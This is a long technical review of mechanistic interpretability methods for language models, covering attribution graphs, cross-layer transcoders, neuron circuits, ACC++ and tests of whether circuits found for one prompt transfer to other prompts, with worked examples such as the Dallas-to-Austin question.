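These graphs are known to work poorly on multiple-choice questions. When Haiku answered a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to tokens after "(b)". It didn't show how the model had picked 1945, because that choice determined where the attention heads attended, and the graph takes attention as given. For the same reason, a graph for the sarcoidosis question would probably leave out the medical reasoning. Kamath and colleagues later developed their method of tracing attention to fill this gap.

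### Could the replacement reach the answer another way?

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows that a transcoder can reproduce an MLP block's output without computing it the same way. Similarly, two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps.

Olah's toy network calculates the absolute value of each number in its input separately, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on it normally learns the same solution. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this input and produces all three outputs at once. The original network has no such shortcut, but training rewards the transcoder for using one active feature instead of three.

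The first reply is that a transcoder has limited room to diverge, because it has to reproduce the true result after every layer. If two sorting algorithms had to match after every step, they would probably be the same algorithm. The second is to change the training, as Olah did by adding a penalty for differences in how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. The results come from a single-layer network, and Olah calls them preliminary.

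The first reply is weaker for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, demonstrates the problem using a two-layer network that takes four binary inputs. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second computes whether both are true. The CLT reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final result.

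This happens because the training penalty increases a lot when another feature activates in a later layer, but only a little when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty seems to affect CLTs for real language models in the same way. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas transcoders trained for each layer had similar numbers across layers. But this evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 Small.

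One commenter replied that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the post hadn't tested. That standard is reasonable for some purposes, such as predicting when a model will fail, but it isn't enough to tell whether a model worked through an intermediate step, because a lookup table and a two-step calculation can give the same results.

### Circuits made of neurons

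Neurons are part of the original model, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers gave up on neurons too soon, and that two changes make neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits.

One change is to measure each neuron's activation before the block combines it with the others. Earlier comparisons used the numbers in the block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

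RelP is a method for scoring neurons. It replaces each nonlinear operation in the model with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient in this simplified model. It needs one backward pass, whereas the version of integrated gradients it was compared with used ten. The simplified model is used only to calculate scores, and the resulting circuits are tested in the original model.

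Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". For each of four sentence types, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. A circuit of about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. Around 100 were enough to control the model's behaviour.

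This is strong evidence that a few neurons can matter a great deal, but these are capability circuits, not circuits for single prompts. They also leave the attention heads running, so they don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. A circuit with few neurons can still need many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges as well, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

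Ameisen and colleagues had also compared CLT features with neurons, after setting all weakly active neurons to zero, and the features did much better. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because it didn't test the full set of neurons with the same tracing method.

### Are neurons readable as they stand?

A small circuit helps only if people can understand its parts. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that they often can. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay attributes much of that evidence to weak tools and flawed architectures. It reports preliminary audits of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about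 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically at Goodfire in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that:

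- Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had a single role or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- For strong activations, simulating a neuron from its description recovered 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that such a simulation could restore.

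The simulation result is the most impressive, because it tests whether a description captures enough of what a neuron does to replace it. Telling activating passages from random text is an easier test. A description such as "Colorado" could pass it even if the neuron responded to all western states, so passages about Utah would be a harder check. The average loss rises only slightly, but a particular answer could still depend on many weak activations, which matters for a query circuit.

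Nanda and colleagues couldn't trace the lookup of athletes' sports to particular neurons in Pythia-2.8B, an older model. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may have made neurons more selective, especially gated MLP blocks, where each activation is the product of two signals. If so, both findings could be correct for the models studied.

### One question under three methods

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Researchers have traced how models complete this prompt, or a close variant, using attribution graphs, neuron circuits and ACC++, the method that traces the signals behind each head's attention.

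| | Attribution graph | Neuron circuit | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma-2 2B |
| Role of "Dallas" | Activates "Texas" features and also supports "Austin" directly | Neurons for Texas places, alongside "Texas" neurons | A late head at "is" attends to it |
| Role of "capital" | Activates "say a capital" features | "Capital" and "say a capital" neurons | A head at "is" attends to it |
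| Source of "Austin" | "Texas" and "say a capital" features, partly through "say Austin" features | "Say Austin" neurons | The head that attends to "Dallas", with support from two MLP blocks and another head |
| Interventions | Suppressing groups of features and swapping in another state | Changing the strength of six groups and of one neuron | None reported with the trace |

The attribution graph has the best support. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is particularly convincing because the graph predicts a specific new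 answer, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

The direct route from Dallas to Austin is less certain. Lindsey and colleagues interpret it as a shortcut alongside the two-step route, but CLTs can make a two-step computation look like a single step. One could test this by suppressing the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal strength. If "Austin" still became less likely, the shortcut would probably be real. The same bias makes the Texas step more credible, because CLTs tend to omit intermediate steps rather than add false ones.

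For the neuron circuit, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on the Dallas question. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They find it striking that these match the groups found earlier in Haiku, but they already knew that result when they chose the 23 neurons. Some of the labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words that end in "un".

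Their interventions are better evidence. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. They also tested a single "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, each about a different city. In most cases, changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This suggests that the model has the state available when it answers, which fits the two-step account.

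The ACC++ trace contains more detail about attention and less about the facts. Franco and colleagues found that the MLP block in layer 17 adds a signal at "is", automatically labeled "geographic associations", that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". The head then moves information about Austin to the end of the prompt. The trace has no Texas step, but this isn't evidence against one, because ACC++ wouldn't trace earlier computation at the "Dallas" position. The words "capital of the state" come before "Dallas", so earlier components could already have computed the answer there.

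In all three accounts, the model uses "Dallas" and "capital" through partly separate routes that join before the answer. The first two also include an intermediate representation of Texas, which interventions support in both models. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because each method was used on a different model. A direct comparison should be possible in Gemma-2 2B, because open-source software from Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues can build attribution graphs for it, and Arora and colleagues have also tested neuron circuits in it.

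### What the extra detail costs

Training the transcoder is the most compute-intensive part of producing attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma-2 9B would take 3,844 hours. Researchers can then use the same CLT for any number of prompts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' software works with existing transcoders for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

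| | Needed in advance | Computation for each prompt | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder | One backward pass for each feature traced | Hundreds of labelled features |
| Neuron circuit | Descriptions of the neurons | One backward pass to score neurons, and more for edges | 257 neurons for the Dallas question |
| ACC++ | Nothing | One forward pass, plus calculations for each head | 215 edges on average for IOI in Gemma-2 2B |
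| Query circuit | A corrupted prompt and nine paraphrases | Ten rounds of scoring, plus a test of each circuit | 5,000 edges between heads and MLP blocks |

Training the smaller CLT would take as long as running Wu and Barez's search on about 5,700 astronomy questions, ignoring differences in hardware and model size. This supports their complaint about how much computation replacement models require, at least for someone who wants to explain only a few answers.

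But their search produces a list of unlabelled components, and someone still has to work out what each one contributed. With features and neurons, researchers can do much of the labelling once and reuse it for new prompts. Arora and colleagues, for instance, used existing descriptions of Llama's neurons, each the best of 20 written by a language model. They still had to do considerable manual work to choose and group the relevant units, although they have since automated much of it.

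The easiest way to get more detail from a query circuit may be to look inside the MLP blocks it already contains. For the sarcoidosis question, one could score the neurons in those blocks and look for any that respond to steroids. If the model uses the link between steroids and bone damage, suppressing those neurons should make "avascular necrosis" less likely, but the model should still be able to answer with a letter.

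## Whether different prompts use different mechanisms

A capability circuit explains the answer to a particular prompt only if the model uses the same mechanism for all prompts of that kind. If the model uses several mechanisms, averaging over prompts mixes them together and may leave out one that only a few prompts use.

Circuits found from different prompts usually contain different edges. Franco and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-2 Small's IOI circuits fall into two groups depending on the order of the names. Such differences may arise because the model computes the answer differently, or because several sets of edges would work and the search picks different ones even though the model computes the answer the same way.

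### A faithful circuit can mix two mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao tested what averaging does to a mixture in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They deliberately combined two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in each of two boxes and the model has to name the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then measured their faithfulness (as NFS) on each task:

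| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet the mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit, so its scores alone would give no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms.

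Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges are also in at least one of the single-task circuits. 28% are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The budget probably helped the circuit include both mechanisms, since 5% of this model's edges is about 80,000. A much smaller circuit might have had room for only one.

Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of a model and a pair of tasks that they tested with EAP-IG, and in GPT-2 Small when they corrupted each edge directly instead of estimating its effect. With plain EAP, the pattern didn't hold in two of nine cases. In one of these, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging had largely dropped one of the mechanisms. Averaging can therefore go wrong by merging separate mechanisms or by dropping one, and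 high faithfulness on the whole dataset doesn't rule out merging.

### Variants of the same task

Addition and entity binding would be expected to use different circuits, but it is less clear whether a model uses several mechanisms within what people call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing one thing at a time. For example, some IOI sentences had three people instead of two, and others replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on the other variants' prompts.

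A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain, typically about 6 percentage points. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous. In Llama, for example, the circuit for IOI sentences with three people had a faithfulness of 0.98 on sentences with two people. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on sentences with three people, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The model might use different mechanisms for the two kinds of sentences, or it might use one mechanism that needs extra parts when there are more names to rule out.

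The 7 pairs that failed both ways are better evidence of different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters caused such a failure in all three models. In entity binding, two models had separate circuits for questions about the last of eight boxes and questions about certain earlier ones. But even in these pairs, the borrowed circuits had faithfulness scores from 0.39 to 0.96. Circuits borrowed between addition and entity binding scored only −0.17 and 0.12, so the mechanisms in each pair probably have a lot in common.

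The count of 7 might also be too low, because the test penalises a circuit if its effect is smaller than the model's but not if it is larger. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for lists of eight boxes had an NFS of 1.98 on lists of two. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit's effect was nearly twice the model's and its NDF would be 0.02.

### Grouping prompts by their edge scores

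If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, one can try to separate the prompts before looking for a circuit. Rai and colleagues call this approach data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works like this:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers that preserve the main differences between prompts.
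4. Sort the prompts into groups with similar numbers, using a standard clustering method.
5. Find one circuit for each group in the usual way.

When the method was given prompts from different tasks, every group it formed contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, it divided a mixture of IOI sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups, four of IOI sentences and three of sequences. So edge scores from a single prompt, though noisy, contain enough information to identify what kind of prompt produced them.

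The results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, the groups mostly separated the two variants. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed this less clearly. Random groups produced a visible boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than dividing the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also gave the method the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

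Wu and colleagues found a sharper division when they drew a separate circuit from each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts used many sentence patterns to test whether the model matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits formed two groups, with considerable overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

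The division may arise from the position of the noun that differs between the original and corrupted prompts. In some patterns, this noun is the last word, so its number is already available where the model has to predict the verb. In others, it comes earlier, and an attention head has to carry the information forward. This would be a real difference in mechanism, although it would depend on the noun's position and not on the wording as such. Wu and colleagues inferred the division mainly from the overlap between circuits and the similarity of their scores, and didn't systematically run each group's circuits on the other's prompts.

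Overlap alone can be a misleading guide to whether two prompts use the same mechanism. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.35, lower than most of the pairs that failed to transfer both ways. Yet each addition circuit worked well on the other's prompts, with a faithfulness of 0.90 in one direction and 1.00 in the other.

### Different circuits for the same computation

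Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this happens often. Their task requires the same computation whatever words the prompt contains. Each prompt has five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model must produce the sixth word, which it can do by finding the earlier sequence and copying the word that followed it.

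The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They made four sets of prompts, each with more common words than the last, and a fifth with words sampled according to their frequency. They then used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did this for three independent samples of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

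In all five models, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference was statistically reliable and suggested at first that the circuits were specialised, but it was very small. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variation was therefore unrelated to word frequency.

The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In the largest model, they gave the right word 88% of the time on their own band and 86% on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% in the largest model. One would expect this if the model has several interchangeable routes and each search keeps a slightly different selection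 of them.

Another test, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, is less convincing than it looks. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. This helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. But in every model, the gain on that band equals the whole difference between the common edges and the full circuit, even though the researchers report that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would help the other bands too.

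Their best evidence comes from a patching experiment that doesn't depend on circuits. They took the vector at the last position of a prompt with words from one frequency band and patched it into a prompt with words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched vector at least 94% of the time at the most effective layer. The results were almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. The models therefore represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words, at least by that layer.

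The search can choose different edges for the same computation. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the other. An edge can also be so close to ACDC's threshold for removal that a trivial change in the prompts determines whether it stays. Consistent with this, when the researchers scored the edges with EAP-IG, those specific to one band mostly ranked near or below the cut-off for inclusion, while the common edges ranked well above it.

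These findings conflict less with those of Rai and colleagues than they seem to. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues might have counted this as a one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to circuit size, because the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Size can't explain the one-way transfers between task variants, where every circuit had the same number of edges. But both sets of results fit the idea that a circuit found on harder prompts often contains what is needed for easier ones.

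Varying word frequency is also a modest change that keeps the rule and the layout of the prompt the same, so there was little reason to expect the model to need a second mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues got similar results when they varied word frequency in a test of verb agreement. Their finding supports their warning against inferring different mechanisms from different edges, but it doesn't show that models use one mechanism across the larger changes that Rai and colleagues made.

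### Keeping a whole node or only the selected edges

Whether a circuit seems to transfer also depends on which edges keep their ordinary values during the test. In an edge-level test, only the circuit's own edges do. In a source-level test, if the circuit contains any edge leaving a node, all edges leaving that node keep their ordinary values.

Suppose a head has edges to 200 later inputs, and the circuit contains two of them. An edge-level test corrupts the other 198. A source-level test keeps all 200, so the head can still influence the answer through edges the search rejected. This comes closer to testing the list of nodes than the circuit itself.

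Bayat Makou and colleagues ran both tests on the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher under the source-level test than under the other, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. The source-level test therefore made edges that were far from sufficient on their own look like a nearly complete circuit.

This matters for comparisons between prompts because large circuits often share many nodes. If a source-level test restores all the edges from those nodes, two circuits can appear to work equally well on each other's prompts even when their selected edges alone would not. Wu and Barez avoid this problem by corrupting every edge outside the circuit, which makes their test stricter than those in studies that keep whole heads and MLP blocks.

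### Can the transfer test detect a real difference?

A finding that circuits are interchangeable would mean little if the test always gave that result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and give an answer memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

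Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the model. In six models, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not memory, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers impaired memory but not copying, as the check required.

In these six, the same procedure clearly separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Adding the edges specific to one rule to the shared edges did not help with the other rule (a transfer of −0.06, where 1 would mean that they helped both rules equally).

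This check is valuable because it shows that the test can detect different mechanisms. But the two rules were unusually easy to separate, since one needed attention heads and the other needed MLP blocks. The check doesn't show that the method could distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as those for the name and letter versions of IOI probably do.

### How much circuits change by chance

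Before attributing a difference between two circuits to their prompts, one needs to know how much circuits differ when the kind of prompt stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured this for EAP-IG on three tasks in three models, including Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used bootstrap resampling, which creates new datasets of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original one. Some prompts appear several times and others are left out. They repeated this 100 times, and also tried fresh datasets and paraphrased prompts:

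| What changed | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Bootstrapping may have caused the most variation because a bootstrapped dataset contains, on average, only about 63% of the original prompts, with repeats making up the rest. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing them did, so an overlap of 0.56 between the circuits for two sets of prompts is not evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them.

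The error rates are another reason for caution. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 44% of prompts explains the model poorly, so some of the variation is between circuits that didn't work well. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

They also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Instability means the circuit changes when the data or settings change, and more prompts or better scores might reduce it. Non-identifiability means several circuits fit the evidence equally well, so even unlimited data wouldn't single one out. Their experiments measure instability but can't show how much of it would remain with perfect scores.

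Better scoring does help somewhat. Wu and colleagues call their correction to EAP-IG conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). For each number in the vector that an edge carries, it calculates:

score = Σₖ *g*ₖ (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

Here *a*ₖ is the value at step *k* on the way from the corrupted prompt to the original, and *g*ₖ is the slope of the answer's score at that step.

For example, suppose edge A's value rises by 1 over the first half of the path, where the slope is 4, then stays constant over the second half, where the slope is 0. Edge B's value rises steadily by 1 over the whole path, with a constant slope of 3. The real effects are 4 for A and 3 for B. EAP-IG multiplies each edge's total change by its average slope, so it scores A at 2 and B at 3 and ranks them in the wrong order. CEAP gives the correct values.

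Wu and colleagues tested whether this makes circuits more stable by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. Across three tasks and four models, the circuits that CEAP found from different sets overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. CEAP therefore removes some variation caused by poor scoring. Variation caused by interchangeable edges remains, as should real differences between prompts.

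### Running each circuit on the other's prompts

The best way to tell a real difference from an artefact is to run each circuit on the other's prompts. Overlap is a poor substitute:

| Prompts compared | Model | Overlap | Prompts' own circuit | Circuit from the other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and memorised answers | Small transformers | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| IOI with names and with letters | GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.73 and 0.83 | 0.60 and 0.56 |
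| Addition in figures and in words | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.90 and 1.00 |
| Copying words of different frequencies | Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The first and last rows give accuracy and the other two give faithfulness, so values can only be compared within a row. The middle two pairs of circuits have similar overlaps, but the IOI circuits lose much of their faithfulness on each other's prompts, while the addition circuits lose almost none.

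The right comparison is between two circuits on the same prompt, not between one circuit's scores on two prompts. Wu and colleagues found that when the clue changes the model's output only slightly, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while minor edges contribute about as much as usual. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of the total effect, so its score can drop on a new prompt even if the model uses the same mechanism, only more weakly.

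The average overlap of about 0.3 between query circuits from different IOI sentences doesn't establish that the model treats those sentences differently. Wu and Barez's search with paraphrases includes half of a transfer test, because it runs circuits found with nine paraphrases on the original question. Some of these circuits do better on that question than the circuit built from its own scores. This suggests that many of the differences between the circuits come from noise or interchangeable edges, not from a special way of handling each wording.

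One could also run all ten circuits on all ten versions of the question. If each circuit did best on the version it came from, the circuits would be specific to the wording. If some circuits did well on every version and others did badly on all of them, the versions would probably share a mechanism that some circuits capture better than others. If the scores showed neither pattern, the circuit that scored best on the original question might have done so by chance. This would take 100 tests instead of 10, without scoring any more edges.

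One could then try the winning circuit on other questions. If the sarcoidosis circuit worked just as well for a question about a broken wrist, it would explain how the model answers medical questions with four options, but not why the model chose necrosis for this patient. If the circuit worked only on versions of the sarcoidosis question, it would be more likely to contain something specific to the case.

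Even if one circuit worked on every medical question, it would still be useful to study single answers. When a circuit found on one prompt also works on another, the same edges are sufficient for both prompts, but they may carry different information. Each edge also covers all token positions, so two prompts could use the same edge at different positions. For example, the same edges might carry "sarcoidosis" to the answer options in one question and "fracture" in another. Explaining each answer would then require identifying the information those edges carried.

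## Tests that can count against a circuit explanation

The main evidence for a query circuit is that its score on one prompt is close to the model's. A wrong explanation can also meet this standard, so tests that it would probably fail are worth running too. Researchers have developed several, mostly for capability circuits. The strongest require them to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

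### Running the circuit alone, and the model without it

A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the model's answer when every edge outside it carries corrupted values. It is necessary if the model no longer gives that answer when only the circuit's edges carry corrupted values, which amounts to running the circuit's complement.

If a circuit isn't sufficient, it probably lacks something needed to produce the answer. If it isn't necessary, the rest of the model can produce the answer without it, as happens in GPT-2 Small when backup heads replace the name mover heads. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because models have redundant pathways.

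Wu and Barez's circuit complements had low NDF. This is weak evidence that the circuits are necessary, because complements scored low even when the circuit itself couldn't reproduce the answer.

Suppose a model needs every edge in a chain of ten to produce an answer. A circuit with all ten reproduces the answer, and its complement fails. A bad circuit with one of the ten edges and 4,999 irrelevant ones can't reproduce the answer, but its complement also fails because it lacks that one edge. A low complement score therefore shows at most that the circuit contains something indispensable, which could be an edge the model needs for almost any prompt.

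Wu and Barez reply that a circuit and its complement can both fail because neither contains all the edges needed to produce the answer. This is right, but it means the complement test can't distinguish a good circuit from a poor one.

NDF also makes the test easier to pass, because it penalises overshooting. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 with the question and 1 without it. If removing a circuit raises the logit difference to 7.5, the complement gets an NDF of 0, although the model now favours the right answer more strongly. Reporting the complement's logit difference as well, and comparing it with the effect of removing 5,000 random edges, would help.

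Researchers also have to decide what counts as the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, left all MLP blocks running when they tested their IOI circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids tests that ablate the rest of the model because the rest is hard to define, especially for a single component.

### Formal tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

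- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. To estimate the effect of a useless edge, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from them. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

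They applied the tests to two circuits that they knew to be correct, because a program had compiled them into the model's weights, and to four that researchers had found in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation (small model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
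| IOI (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A later year for a war's end (GPT-2 Small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass. The equivalence test also doesn't account for how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that scores far above it on some inputs and far below it on others can pass.

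Despite these failures, the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, which rules out the idea that it performs well by chance. The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size usually lacks something important. If an answer needs 50 particular edges, the chance that a random 90% of the edges includes them all is about 0.5%.

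For both GPT-2 Small circuits, removing the circuit by replacing its values with those from a corrupted prompt changed the score more than replacing the values in the whole model. This didn't happen when the researchers set values to zero instead. The effect likely arises because a fully corrupted model answers the corrupted prompt, while a partly corrupted one receives conflicting signals and can end up further from the original answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality. The same effect would give a query circuit's complement an NDF of 0.

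The minimality test could help shrink query circuits. Shi and colleagues were able to remove about half the edges from the war circuit and 20% from the IOI circuit without making them much less faithful. The equivalence and independence tests are harder to apply to a query circuit because they compare scores over many prompts.

### Is the circuit specific to the task?

A circuit could be sufficient and necessary for an answer but consist mostly of parts the model needs for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

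They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They then set those components to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost on 200 other prompts.

The specificity gap compares this loss with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. If removing the addition circuit costs the model 60 points on addition, and removing another task's circuit costs it 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and for two kinds of unit, whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and single neurons:

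| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with removing a random set, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are therefore consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. Most of the 5.4-point gap for RelP comes from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points. In the other three, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results.

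The gap for components is small because removing any task's circuit disables most of the model's MLP blocks, which would damage almost any task. Gemma-2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit has room for 24 components. On average, EAP-IG fills at least 20 of those places with MLP blocks. Prompts' circuits in the Llama models include more heads but still contain most of the MLP blocks.

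Li and Subramani also removed only the components that two tasks' circuits didn't share. For addition, the effect was highly specific, with a loss of 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the unshared components harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task the components came from, or more.

One reply, which Li and Subramani discuss, is that reuse may be a real and useful property of models. A general way to retrieve information from a prompt could help with many tasks, and a correct circuit should include it. That seems right, but a list of general-purpose parts doesn't explain why the model gave one answer instead of another.

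Another reply is that query circuits consist of edges, whereas this study removed whole components. Two circuits can share an MLP block but use different edges into and out of it. A direct test would remove the sarcoidosis circuit's edges while the model answers an astronomy question. If this harmed the answer as much as removing the astronomy question's own circuit, the sarcoidosis circuit would explain little about how the model answers the medical question.

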